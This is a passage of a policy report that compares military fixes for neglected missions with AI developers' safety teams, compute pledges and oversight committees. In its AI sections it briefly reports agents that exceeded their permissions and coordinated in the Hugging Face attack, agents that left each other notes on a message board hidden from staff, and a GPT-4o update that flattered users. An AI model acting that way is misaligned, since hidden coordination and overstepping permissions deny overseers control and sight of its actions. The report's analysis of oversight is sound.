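The assistant secretary's office has been the least successful part of the reform. The post was vacant at first, and three decades later Congress was still trying to strengthen the office. A law for fiscal year 2017 gave the assistant secretary a role similar to that of the services' civilian heads. Current law makes the commander's main functions subject to the assistant secretary's "authority, direction, and control", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Special Operations Forces (SOF)* (2025).

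The office had trouble using this power. Defense One's *As Spotlight Fades, What Next for Special Operators?* reported in late 2020 that the job had changed hands eight times during President Trump's first term and was still three levels below the Secretary. Mark Mitchell, who had held it briefly, complained of resistance within the department and "half-hearted implementation" of the 2017 reform. Such turnover would weaken any office, whatever its legal powers, because the services can wait for the next person.

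On November 12, 2026, the Pentagon announced that it was raising the office to the level of the service secretaries. It promised at least $45 million a year, 100 staff and direct authority over special operations budgets and purchases. The change isn't yet secure because, according to the Congressional Research Service, it would require amendments to existing laws. That the office still needed its own staff and money after 40 years suggests Congress gave the civilian advocate a title in 1986 without the resources to match.

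The command grew even though the office was weak, which suggests that the budget category and the four-star commander mattered more. Oversight may have suffered, however. Special operations are often secret and politically risky, and Luke Hartig, who had worked in the office, told Defense One that the assistant secretary's job includes judging their effect on foreign policy. When that job is vacant or changes hands every few months, fewer civilians are able to question how the commander uses his large budget.

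### Have special operations become too ordinary?

Jonathan Schroden, who directs work on special operations at the research organization CNA, argued in 2020 that success had created a new problem. Special operations forces exist to find unorthodox solutions to difficult problems, but political leaders came to trust them so much that they also gave them easier jobs, such as training foreign armies in peaceful countries. In some cases, the military services deliberately handed them routine work that the services did not want.

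The command's leaders had noticed this problem much earlier. General Charles Holland, who led the command during the invasion of Afghanistan, tried to hand some of its training missions, including one with Georgia's army, to conventional troops. His successor, General Bryan Brown, also pushed to give up work that other forces could do. Schroden's later complaint suggests they had limited success, although he does not measure how much time ordinary tasks take.

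Some of this work may be worth keeping. Training foreign forces has long been part of the special operations mission, and it can build relationships that are useful in a crisis. But routine work can use up the time and people needed for the hardest missions. Feickert reported in 2011 that frequent deployments were already cutting into language training and making it difficult for troops to attend the courses they needed. Paying for more courses would not have solved this, because the troops were away on deployment.

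## Which fixes worked for other neglected military missions?

Special operations eventually received a command, a protected budget and a supporting law. Other neglected missions received less. Mine warfare got a command that didn't control its own money. The fight against roadside bombs had plenty of money, but only while the wars lasted. GPS had neither a command nor a protected budget, and it survived because the Secretary of Defense's office would not let the Air Force cancel it.

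### Mine warfare: a command without a budget

Mines were responsible for 14 of the 18 US Navy ships destroyed or damaged between 1950 and 1998, according to *Navy Mine Warfare* (1998), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. Yet clearing mines is slow work done by small ships, and the Navy has never treated it as central. The National Research Council's *Naval Mine Warfare* (2001) found that many officers believed, with good reason, that a mine warfare post hurt their chances of promotion. In exercises, a ship that hit a mine often returned to action almost immediately.

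The National Research Council blamed the neglect on the Navy's long focus on fighting in deep water, and counted only two ships damaged by missile or air attack since the Second World War. But past losses are an imperfect guide to need, because the Navy was preparing mainly for a war with the Soviet Union that never happened.

According to an essay from the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association, the Navy created Mine Warfare Command in 1975 under a two-star admiral who advised the head of the Navy directly. Six years later, GAO's *An Assessment of the Navy's Mine Warfare Mission* found too few ships, many of them in poor condition, and no money set aside for the helicopters the Navy planned to buy. A 1982 article from the Institute judged the Navy no better prepared than it had been in the Korean War, when clearing a channel for a landing at Wonsan took ten days longer than planned.

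The Navy was still unprepared for mines in 1987, when it began escorting oil tankers through the Persian Gulf. *A Brief History of U.S. Naval Mine Warfare in the Persian Gulf* (Wills, 2026) recounts that a senator asked beforehand whether any minesweepers would go. A senior official said no, and added that Admiral William Crowe did not see mines as a significant threat. Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had also led the opposition to the special operations bills. The first tanker under escort hit a mine that July. In April 1988 another mine nearly sank the frigate Samuel B. Roberts. The mine's design dated from the First World War, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Mine Gap* (2026).

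In the 1991 Gulf War, two Iraqi mines, one costing about $10,000 and the other about $1,500, did $21.6 million of damage to American warships, according to GAO's *Navy Mine Warfare* (1996). The officer in charge of mine clearing had a staff of 23 people from 21 commands. Fortunately, they had four months to train before they had to clear any mines.

The Navy responded by giving Mine Warfare Command operational control of mine-clearing ships, helicopters and bomb disposal units. GAO's *Mine Warfare* (1992) supported the change but warned that its success depended on the Navy providing enough resources.

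### A law the Pentagon could satisfy by itself

Congress had tried to secure those resources in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1992 and 1993* (1991). Under the act, responsibility for developing mine-clearing systems would move from the Navy to an under secretary of defense unless the Secretary of Defense certified each year that the Navy had an up-to-date plan and enough money to carry it out. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs also had to find the money sufficient.

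The Pentagon certified the budget every year, at least until GAO reviewed the process in 1998. Most officials told the auditors that the requirement was useful because it drew attention to mine warfare. But the Secretary's staff had been unwilling to challenge the Navy's spending, and the chairman reviewed the budget only after the Navy had settled it. Each certification also covered only one year, although new equipment takes many years to develop. GAO noted that Congress extended the requirement through 2003 without strengthening it. Congress later extended it through 2011.

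Personal pressure from the Secretary of Defense had a more visible effect. In November 1997, Secretary William Cohen, who had co-sponsored the special operations law as a senator, expressed concern about the Navy's commitment to mine warfare, and the Navy added about $110 million to its plans for the following years. The increase was modest, since the Navy already planned to spend $1.5 billion on mine warfare research over six years. In April 1998, Cohen ordered the Navy to protect the program from further cuts.

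The Navy had also spent $1.2 billion on such research since 1992 without getting any system ready for production. It canceled one sonar after 19 years of development. Technical problems caused some of the delays, but the Navy had also cut research funds after budget approval, much as the services had once diverted money from special operations.

Larger budgets alone would not have solved the problem. In the 1990s the Navy was spending about $1.5 billion on 12 coastal minehunters that could not cross an ocean under their own power. It had wanted them to keep American harbors open in a war with the Soviet Union, and it kept buying them after the Soviet Union collapsed. By 2007 it had retired all 12 to save money.

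Setting aside money for a mission can end up limiting its funding, because an amount meant as a minimum can easily become a maximum. The National Research Council thought mine warfare needed about 30 percent more money and recommended relaxing a "cap (or fence)" on the field's research budget.

### No minesweepers in the Gulf

The Navy dissolved Mine Warfare Command in 2006 and gave its remaining duties to a command that also dealt with submarines. In 2015, it moved them to a command concerned mainly with surface ships. The Naval Institute essay criticized this arrangement because captains with many other duties now shared the work and no admiral focused on it. In November 2016, Navy leaders approved another group to oversee mine warfare, Inside Defense reported.

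Congress also barred the Navy from retiring some mine-clearing equipment until the Navy secretary certified that adequate replacements were available. Inside Defense reported that a senior admiral thought certifying replacements for each item was too complex, so the Navy planned to rely on one broad mine warfare plan. A broad plan makes it harder for Congress to see whether a particular replacement works.

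In June 2025 the Navy secretary approved the retirement of the last four minesweepers based in Bahrain. Three littoral combat ships, which are faster and can carry mine-clearing equipment, replaced them over the following months. When the United States attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, none of the three was in the Gulf, and the retired minesweepers were on their way home for disposal. Iran laid mines in the Strait of Hormuz that spring. The Navy had four minesweepers left, all in Japan, and 28 minesweeping helicopters of a model no longer produced, according to Military Times (2026).

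A Navy official told Military Times (2026) that the new ships could deal with mines from a safer distance than the old ones. But Naval News' *U.S. Navy Stages for Mine Clearance as Hormuz Blockade Begins* described persistent problems with the new ships' equipment that had left some of it unfit for combat. Even the head of the Navy, Admiral Daryl Caudle, said that ships built specifically to deal with mines were the best solution.

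Wills disputes the charge that the Navy forgot about mines. He argues that the Navy has moved toward helicopters and unmanned systems, and that withdrawing lightly defended ships before the war reduced the risk to them. The old minesweepers would probably have had to leave too.

In late August, US Central Command announced that it had cleared the main shipping routes, about four months after starting. Days earlier, Iran's deputy foreign minister had said that only Iran knew where the mines were. *Navy has cleared mines from the Strait of Hormuz, CENTCOM says* reports that Navy divers and SEALs led the work (Slayton, 2026). The four months are not a fair measure of neglect, because Caudle had told Congress that full-scale clearing could happen only in an "uncontested environment" (Fabey, *US Navy forces must wait for ‘uncontested environment' to clear mines*). Still, the Navy's heavy reliance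 on SEALs is striking, because they belong to a mission that Congress had given its own budget.

The Navy is again looking for improvements. According to Naval News' *U.S. Navy Looks to Fleet-wide Expeditionary Mine Warfare*, a Navy bomb disposal unit will evaluate a new form of mine clearing.

### GPS: saved from its own lead organization

In the 1960s the Army, Navy and Air Force each worked on their own satellite navigation system. The Navy's Transit was fully operational by 1964, but it worked only for slow-moving ships and could take 15 minutes to find a position. The Air Force wanted a system that could track fast aircraft continuously. A joint committee was supposed to bring the programs together, but Presley and Stinton found that the discoveries shared there only helped each service improve its own design.

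In April 1973 the Deputy Secretary of Defense made the Air Force the lead organization, responsible for developing one system for everyone. The Air Force took this as approval of its own design and submitted it nearly unchanged. A Pentagon review board rejected it for ignoring the other services' needs.

The program's leaders met over Labor Day weekend and worked out a compromise. They kept the Air Force's signals but adopted the Navy's more advanced atomic clocks. They also changed the orbits, because the Navy feared having no coverage of the Indian and South Pacific Oceans if money ran out after the first satellites. The Pentagon approved the new design in December.

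Leading the program did not make the Air Force value it. Many senior officers cared more about buying aircraft, and the head of Strategic Air Command canceled an order for 600 receivers. In 1979, wider cuts to military research took about $500 million from the program's budget for 1980 to 1985. The Air Force then tried to more or less end the program. In June 1980 it requested $16.3 million, about 7 percent of the $234.5 million the program office needed.

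The Secretary's office restored the full amount. The House voted to cancel the program in 1981, but the Senate supported it. As a compromise, Congress provided $200 million for research and nothing for buying satellites. The Pentagon moved $20 million from other programs to start buying them anyway, and Congress approved the full purchase the following year.

Owning a mission takes both resources and the will to use them, and the lead organization for GPS did not have both. The program office wanted GPS but depended on a military service that did not want it. The Secretary's office could overrule the service and had access to other experts. Engineers at the Aerospace Corporation, which had proposed the Air Force's original design, had calculated that ordinary bombs guided by GPS could match the accuracy of "smart" bombs at much lower cost.

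Having one lead organization helped. Ivan Getting, Aerospace's president, at first thought GPS was too important to leave to any single service, but he later concluded that giving it to the Air Force had avoided many disputes between agencies. Presley and Stinton also credit the early competition among the services with producing useful technology, though they think the Pentagon let it go on slightly too long.

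The Gulf War ended most of the resistance to GPS. The Pentagon bought 10,000 commercial receivers because it didn't have enough military ones, and civilian use grew quickly afterward. By then, pilots, soldiers and companies would all have complained if the Air Force had stopped paying for the satellites.

The Secretary's office could also force a service to keep paying for a program that should be canceled, and such cases would count against overruling the services. The office is easy to praise for GPS now that everyone uses it.

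### Drones: rescued by demand

Congress tried to fix the Pentagon's drone programs before the Gulf War. It froze their funding in 1988 because the services were duplicating one another's work and had no clear priorities. A joint program office took over management in 1989 but produced little in the 1990s despite its budget. The only American drone in the Gulf War was the Pioneer, an Israeli design that the Navy had bought as a stopgap in 1985 and that the Marines were still flying more than 20 years later.

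The Predator succeeded outside that system. DARPA built it almost entirely from commercially available technology, and it was flying over Bosnia in 1995, a year after its first flight. Presley and Stinton conclude that poor management by the services had held drones back more than technology or money had. The larger Global Hawk came through the same DARPA program but took longer and cost more. Avoiding the normal buying system seems to work best when most of the technology already exists.

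The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq finally made drones popular. The Pentagon's fleet, excluding small battlefield models, grew from 127 drones of five main types in 2002 to 520 of 16 main types in 2006. The Pentagon planned to spend $13 billion on them through 2011, more than four times what it spent in the 1990s.

This growth solved part of the shortage but made coordination harder. In 2007 Deputy Secretary Gordon England created a task force to encourage the services to work together, instead of making the Air Force the lead organization for medium- and high-altitude drones. Presley and Stinton expected little from the task force because it closely resembled an earlier one that could only give advice.

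Shortages also continued. In April 2008 Secretary of Defense Robert Gates said that getting more surveillance aircraft into the war zones had been "like pulling teeth", and he set up his own task force to get them there faster.

The services were least enthusiastic about drones that could replace their pilots. A joint Air Force and Navy combat drone lost its funding in the 2007 budget, and the Air Force used its share of the money to speed up work on a new bomber that might carry a crew. This could have been a sensible choice, since combat drones were unproven, but the Air Force supplied much of the information that others would need to question it. In September 2026, the Pentagon announced an autonomous warfare command, which would give drones a dedicated command for the first time, more than 30 years after the Predator's first flight.

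### Roadside bombs: money without a permanent home

Homemade bombs, which the military calls improvised explosive devices (IEDs), became the leading cause of death for American troops in Iraq. Defeating them took jammers, armor, training and intelligence on the people who built the bombs. No service had a large organization that combined all of these.

The Army set up a small task force to counter improvised explosive devices (IEDs) in 2003. In February 2006 the Pentagon turned the task force's successor into the Joint IED Defeat Organization. Its director, the retired four-star general Montgomery Meigs, reported to the Deputy Secretary of Defense rather than to a service. Congress gave the organization its own fund, and the director could approve projects of up to $25 million himself. From fiscal year 2006 to 2011 the organization received more than $18 billion.

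The Government Accountability Office repeatedly criticized the results. In 2009 it reported that neither the organization nor the services knew about everything the Pentagon was doing to counter roadside bombs. The organization had also paid for training that might mainly serve other purposes, because it lacked clear rules on what to fund. By 2012 it still had no goals for measuring whether its work was succeeding.

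The Pentagon had no complete list of its projects against IEDs, so the auditors then tried to count them. They found 1,340 possible projects since fiscal year 2008. Nineteen organizations were running 107 projects just to counter bombs triggered by cell phones. Some duplication is reasonable in an emergency, because nobody knows which idea will work, but without a list nobody could tell useful competition from waste.

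The organization was supposed to develop equipment quickly and then hand it to the services. But the services often had no money ready, partly because preparing their budgets took longer than finishing the organization's projects. Some services may also have doubted that they would need the equipment after the war.

One of the most important protections against roadside bombs came from outside the Joint IED Defeat Organization. Marine commanders asked for 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles in February 2005, but large numbers did not arrive until after Defense Secretary Robert Gates made them the Pentagon's top buying priority in May 2007. The vehicles, jammers and better intelligence all saved lives. Violence in Iraq also fell sharply after 2007 for reasons that had little to do with equipment, so it is very hard to say how many lives the organization saved.

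The organization lost its independence as the wars wound down. In 2015 the Pentagon made it a permanent agency and gave it a wider range of threats to study. Congress wanted it inside an existing organization, and in 2016 it became part of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works mainly on weapons of mass destruction. This was not necessarily a failure, since an emergency organization should shrink when the emergency ends. But its budget had depended on the wars, and few people inside the services had a reason to defend it.

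### Air Force nuclear weapons: an old core mission

The Air Force came to neglect its nuclear mission after decades of treating it as one of its proudest responsibilities. During the Cold War, Strategic Air Command controlled the bombers and land-based missiles and produced many of the service's leaders. The Air Force dissolved the command in 1992 and divided its forces among other commands. One of these focused mostly on fighters, and the missiles eventually went to another that focused mostly on space.

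On August 29, 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six missiles with nuclear warheads onto a B-52 bomber. The plane flew to Louisiana the next day, and about 36 hours passed before anyone realized the weapons were missing. In March 2008 the Pentagon discovered that it had sent parts for nuclear missiles to Taiwan instead of helicopter batteries. Defense Secretary Robert Gates dismissed the Air Force's secretary and chief of staff that June.

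A task force led by former defense secretary James Schlesinger reported in September 2008 an "unambiguous, dramatic, and unacceptable decline" in the Air Force's commitment to its nuclear mission. It recommended putting nuclear bombers and missiles back under one command. The Air Force set up Global Strike Command in August 2009, and by February 2010 the command had taken over both.

Reorganization didn't solve the personnel problems. In January 2014 the Air Force revealed that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to monthly proficiency tests. The investigation grew to involve close to 100 officers. The pass mark was 90 percent, but officers believed their careers depended on perfect scores. Commanders rewarded the score because it was easy to measure, and officers sacrificed honesty to raise it, which is roughly what Holmström and Milgrom's theory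 would predict.

Former missile officers said the cheating had gone on for years, so it probably began before the command existed and does not prove that the command had failed. But the dedicated command had evidently not ended it in more than four years.

Two further reviews found shortages of staff and equipment. Crews at three missile bases had been sharing one set of tools for attaching warheads, sending it back and forth by FedEx. General Larry Welch, who had told Presley and Stinton that persistent shortages revealed the services' priorities, helped lead one of the reviews. In November 2014 Secretary of Defense Chuck Hagel said nuclear spending would have to rise by about 10 percent a year for five years. The Pentagon also decided to put a four-star general in charge of Global Strike Command, which had started under a three-star general.

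The command has lasted more than 15 years, and the mission has much more money. Some of that money would probably have come anyway, because the missiles and bombers were getting old and relations with Russia had deteriorated.

### Which combinations lasted?

The table compares these missions with special operations. "Senior advocate" means a high-ranking official or officer who argued for the mission outside the units that carried it out.

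| Mission | Dedicated command | Protected budget | Statutory mandate | Lead organization | Senior advocate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special operations | Yes, since 1987 | Yes, fully since 1991 | Yes | No | Strong commander, weak civilian office | Lasting recovery |
| Mine warfare | 1975 to 2006 | No lasting control | Yearly certification | Navy | Occasional | Repeated neglect |
| GPS | No | No | No | Air Force, from 1973 | Secretary's office | Lasting success |
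| Drones | No; joint office from 1989 | Not lasting | Weak | No | Mostly after 2001 | Rapid growth, poor coordination |
| Roadside bombs | Joint organization, 2006 to 2016 | Yes, while the wars lasted | Through yearly funding | Defense Threat Reduction Agency, from 2016 | Deputy Secretary and Gates | Large effort, then absorption |
| Air Force nuclear weapons | Yes, since 2009 | No separate budget | No | Air Force | Gates and Hagel | Lasting command, but a second round of repairs |

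A dedicated command seems to help most when its commander controls money or can count on someone who does. Special operations had the most complete set of fixes and recovered most securely. Global Strike Command has lasted without a separate budget category, but two secretaries of defense had to intervene. Mine Warfare Command lasted 31 years without fixing the neglect, so an organization's survival is a poor measure of its success.

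The two missions with specific laws had very different results. The special operations law gave a commander powers that the services had wanted to keep. Under the mine warfare law, the Pentagon had to confirm that its own spending was adequate, which it could do without changing much.

GPS lasted with the fewest formal protections. The Secretary of Defense's office kept it alive until it had millions of users, and after that, having so many users protected it. A mission like mine clearing is unlikely to be protected this way, because its value is obvious only after somebody lays mines.

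The United States often responds to a neglected military mission by creating a separate organization. Rumbaugh argued in 2020 that the country had done this for more than 40 years instead of holding the military services accountable. From 1994 to 2019, the share of the defense budget going to organizations outside the military departments rose from 13.3 to 17.1 percent, and Special Operations Command accounted for a quarter of the increase. One drawback he noted is that each new organization gives the Secretary of Defense another thing to manage. The added funding also may not last. The Missile Defense Agency's funding doubled in the early 2000s, but by 2019 it was barely above its 1994 level.

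### How much can six cases show?

Six missions are too few to separate the effects of five kinds of fix. For example, the two missions with protected budgets also had current or retired four-star officers in charge from the start. Those missions' success in spending money could have come from the budgets, the officers' influence or both.

They are also unusually famous cases. Historians would have had little reason to write about an official who quietly solved a problem with one memo, so drastic fixes look more necessary than they are. Missions that nobody ever rescued may also be missing, and including them could make every fix look less reliable. The 1984 agreement on air base defense gave the Army clear responsibility but produced no measurable improvement.

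Most of the fixes followed a disaster or heavy losses, which makes their effects hard to isolate. After Desert One or the flight from Minot, leaders would have paid more attention to the mission even without reorganizing. Conditions also tend to improve somewhat after their worst moment. GPS is an exception, because the Secretary's office saved it a decade before it proved its value in the Gulf War. It is therefore fairly good evidence that an advocate above the services helps, though it is only one case.

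Wartime demand is the hardest influence to separate from the effects of these fixes. The number of larger drones roughly quadrupled in four years even though attempts to organize the programs had mostly failed. Some of the growth in special operations after 2001 would probably have happened without a command or a separate budget. But war does not always lead to a lasting recovery for a neglected mission. Mines damaged American ships in 1988 and 1991, and the Navy promised to do better each time, but it began another war in the Gulf in 2026 without a minesweeper there.

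## Do dedicated safety teams and reserved resources last inside AI developers?

AI developers have tried rough equivalents of most of the military fixes. OpenAI has the best-documented record because it has tried four of them, reorganizes often and has lost many safety staff who were willing to talk to reporters.

| Military fix | Company equivalent | Example at OpenAI | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
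| Dedicated command | Dedicated safety team | Superalignment; Preparedness | Senior executives |
| Protected budget | Reserved computing power | A 2023 pledge of 20 percent | The executives who allocate computing power |
| Statutory mandate | Board-level mandate | The board's Safety and Security Committee | The board |
| Senior advocate | Senior executive who argues for safety | Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder | The chief executive, or the advocate by leaving |

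Everyone in the last column works for OpenAI or sits on its board, and OpenAI's leaders can reverse any of these arrangements. By contrast, the Pentagon could stall but not repeal the law that created Special Operations Command.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever, then chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment, and they aimed to solve the main technical problems in four years. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This kind of work most needed a protected budget because no launch depended on it.

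OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Sutskever and Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 remaining members. Bloomberg reported that the company would fold the team's work into its broader research (cited in Goldman, 2024).

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to the promised amount. The team got its computing power from the company's ordinary budget, which executives reassessed every quarter. It could ask for more between reviews, but executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Both also had to supply other teams. Special operations forces had the same problem while the military services still controlled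 their money.

In The New Yorker's later investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its share of the company's computing power at 1 to 2 percent. One researcher said most of that was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. When Leike complained, Murati reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed OpenAI kept better hardware for profitable work, which the company disputes.

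It is harder to tell whether OpenAI broke its promise than whether the team was short of chips because, according to one of Kahn's sources, nobody had defined how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent for three years with most of it in the fourth.

If the pledge meant 5 percent a year, the team should have received 5 percent of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 in the team's first year. One to 2 percent of the company's total would equal that amount only if the total had grown to between two and a half and five times its July 2023 level in less than a year. But if most of the computing power was due in the fourth year, 1 or 2 percent was on schedule, and nobody could have called the promise broken until 2027. Murati's reported remark makes this second reading hard to believe. Even so,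 a team has little to appeal to when its requests are refused if the pledge can mean such different amounts.

OpenAI did not comment for Kahn's article. That summer, five senators sent the company a letter whose first question was whether it would honor the pledge (U.S. Senate, 2024). OpenAI replied that it would. Altman then wrote that the commitment was to safety efforts "across the entire company" (NDTV, 2024).

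The original announcement partly supports him, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI pledged the 20 percent to the problem of aligning superintelligence, and described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. If routine safety testing of the next ChatGPT counts toward the total, OpenAI could keep its promise with work it would have done anyway, much like the practice the Pentagon's analysts called "joint paint".

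The team probably got far less computing power than its members had expected, although most of the people who described the shortage were anonymous and few research teams think they have enough. Leike complained about it publicly, and six people gave Kahn similar accounts at a time when OpenAI's exit agreements threatened the equity of former employees who criticized it. Altman said the company had never enforced that clause and was changing it.

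Executives may have had a reasonable motive for holding back computing power. The New Yorker estimated that the promised amount could be worth more than $1 billion, and a new team of a few dozen people might have wasted much of it. That risk would justify releasing the computing power in stages, but it doesn't explain why executives kept refusing requests from a team so far below its limit. The team still published one of its main experiments, on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, in December 2023.

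Losing Sutskever, its senior advocate, probably made Superalignment's shortage worse. He voted to fire Altman in November 2023, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never went back to work at the company. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after that, though another said it had existed from the start. GPS survived because its advocates in the Secretary of Defense's office outranked the Air Force, whereas Sutskever had less power than the chief executive and lost it in the fight over who should run the company.

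Other safety staff left too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit in April 2024, estimated to Fortune (2024) that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained by that August.

### Does the Preparedness team still exist?

OpenAI created its Preparedness team in late 2023 to assess catastrophic risks. The team started in a stronger position than Superalignment because the company's safety framework tied the team's tests to launches. It also had an unusually broad remit. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* included a workstream for "unknown unknowns", dangers that did not yet have a category, so the team was, at least formally, responsible for finding orphan problems.

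The preparedness team's leaders changed quickly. In July 2024, OpenAI moved its first leader, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down the following spring and became what he called an intern on a healthcare team, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. A spokesperson said several teams shared the preparedness work by then. A former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so siloed that they "could never really tell what we had promised" or who was working on it.

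Decisions about safeguards had meanwhile moved to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders whose chair serves for one year. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects its advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. Because the group can only advise, it has much the same weakness as the Pentagon's drone task force.

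The board committee can, in principle, push back harder, but its membership has been no more stable. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, its members included Altman and five senior employees. By the following April, Altman had left the committee, two of the five employees had left the company and a third had changed jobs. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who sits on OpenAI's board, had taken over as chair.

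In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organizations, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, announced that he was leaving. In a memo seen by Zeff of WIRED, chief research officer Mark Chen put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese. Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years OpenAI had put safety under a research lead.

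In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this to TNW, saying it had strong leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

Both accounts say that senior people in different teams now handle different subjects, and neither says that the work has stopped. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". The accounts disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists, and the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

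To settle this question, outsiders would need to know whether the subject leads share a budget, a staff and a manager whose main job is preparedness. OpenAI had hired a head of preparedness earlier in the year, and that person was still there in July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. OpenAI's statement to TNW did not mention the position.

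For orphan missions, the name of the team matters less than who looks for dangers that span several subjects. The attack on Hugging Face involved hacking, but also agents that exceeded their permissions and coordinated with one another. A cybersecurity lead could reasonably treat the permissions and coordination problems as someone else's responsibility.

The 2025 framework does list some dangers of this kind for further research, such as models that undermine their own safeguards, and it has the Safety Advisory Group review the results. Jain can also see the work on all three subjects. But she has a department to run, and the advisory group's members have other jobs.

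### The rule that outlasted the reorganization

OpenAI's framework had a visible effect within weeks of the disputed change. In August 2026 the company announced that it had paused parts of its AI training for two weeks, its first such pause over safety. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

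A written rule stopped work that was very valuable to the company, even though the team originally responsible for such rules had been split up or at least rearranged. OpenAI also gave its staff new power to pause training runs and evaluations. Automated monitors must alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and those teams must pause the run or evaluation unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

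The new safeguards add an average of 20 percent to the computing power that some parts of training require. This extra computing power should be more secure than Superalignment's, because executives can't give it to another team without also turning off the safeguards. Tying safety resources to a training run suits monitoring, which is part of the run, but it would not have helped Superalignment, whose research was separate from any particular run.

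The pause is limited evidence that the rule works, because OpenAI might have paused without it. The Hugging Face attack had embarrassed the company, and prominent safety experts had signed a public letter calling for coordinated pacing. Smaller training runs and product work continued during the pause. The rule also covers only the dangers named in the framework, which no longer include persuasion.

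### An officer at Anthropic and councils at Google DeepMind

Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework, one senior person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, made sure that the company followed the policy and decided with the chief executive whether a model's safeguards were good enough. The first two officers, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were both co-founders with senior technical jobs. Much like a four-star commander, they would have been hard to mislead about a model and hard for other executives to ignore, but they were also judging models they had helped build.

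An officer can enforce only the company's current policy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers, called Anthropic's framework comparatively detailed but urged the company to reverse a "walk-back on pause commitments" in the third version. The institute campaigns for slower AI development, so it would probably object to any loosening. The index also urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. The two recommendations suggest that Anthropic's senior officer and more stable organization protected its commitments no better than OpenAI's committee protected OpenAI's.

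Google DeepMind relies more on committees. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against the company's AI principles, and its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, focuses on extreme risks from very capable systems. Councils like these can follow work across teams and are less likely to disappear when one person leaves. But their members have other work and depend on the staff who do the testing for information. Google's decision to move its responsibility team into global affairs could therefore affect the councils even if their powers stay the same.

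### Should safety staff sit with the people who build the models?

Chen argued in his memo that safety staff should work inside model teams because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which had made safety work harder than ever to coordinate. He told WIRED that safety should have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users shows why this could help. Expert testers saw the model only after OpenAI had trained it. A safety specialist who was present when engineers added the thumbs-up reward might have predicted the flattery. She could also have suggested a different reward, which would have been easier to agree to than a delayed launch.

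Holmes considered a similar argument in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* (2024), after OpenAI moved the Superalignment researchers into its main research organization instead of keeping them "cloistered". Holmes thought critics had good reason to doubt the new structure. Altman and Brockman wanted a tight feedback loop between safety work and the models under development, which is a sensible way to find faults in the next model. But Superalignment's job was to prepare for systems that did not exist yet, and a team whose priorities come from the next release can easily neglect such research.

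Embedded staff have both a launch to deliver and a danger to investigate, so they and their managers also face the problem that Holmström and Milgrom described. One executive now leads both research and safety at OpenAI, so she can settle a dispute between them before the chief executive or the board hears about it. But the merger also gave a safety specialist more influence over research, because Glaese was head of alignment before her promotion. Outsiders can't yet tell which effect is larger.

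A separate safety team has more freedom to look for problems that no model team has reason to expect. For months before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents left one another notes on a message board that the staff didn't know about. The company says it was closely monitoring only its highest-risk work. Preparedness staff were already spread across several teams by then. A central group might have looked at the rest of the work, but if it had limited staff, it might also have started with the highest-risk work.

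None of OpenAI's safety teams was a fair test of whether separate safety teams can last, though the company's history is often cited as proof that they don't. Superalignment was separate but depended on computing power that others controlled, and Preparedness could test models but could not overrule the leadership. Neither had the arrangement that eventually worked for special operations, in which a commander had his own budget and a legal claim to it.

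The best arrangement is probably to have most safety staff work inside the model teams, where they can influence training early, and a small separate group look for dangers that no single team covers. The separate group could have its own computing power and the right to take disagreements to the board. Costs could be divided much as they are between the US military services and USSOCOM. The model teams would pay for routine tests of their own models, leaving the separate group's computing power for work that nobody else would fund.

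### Where the military comparison weakens

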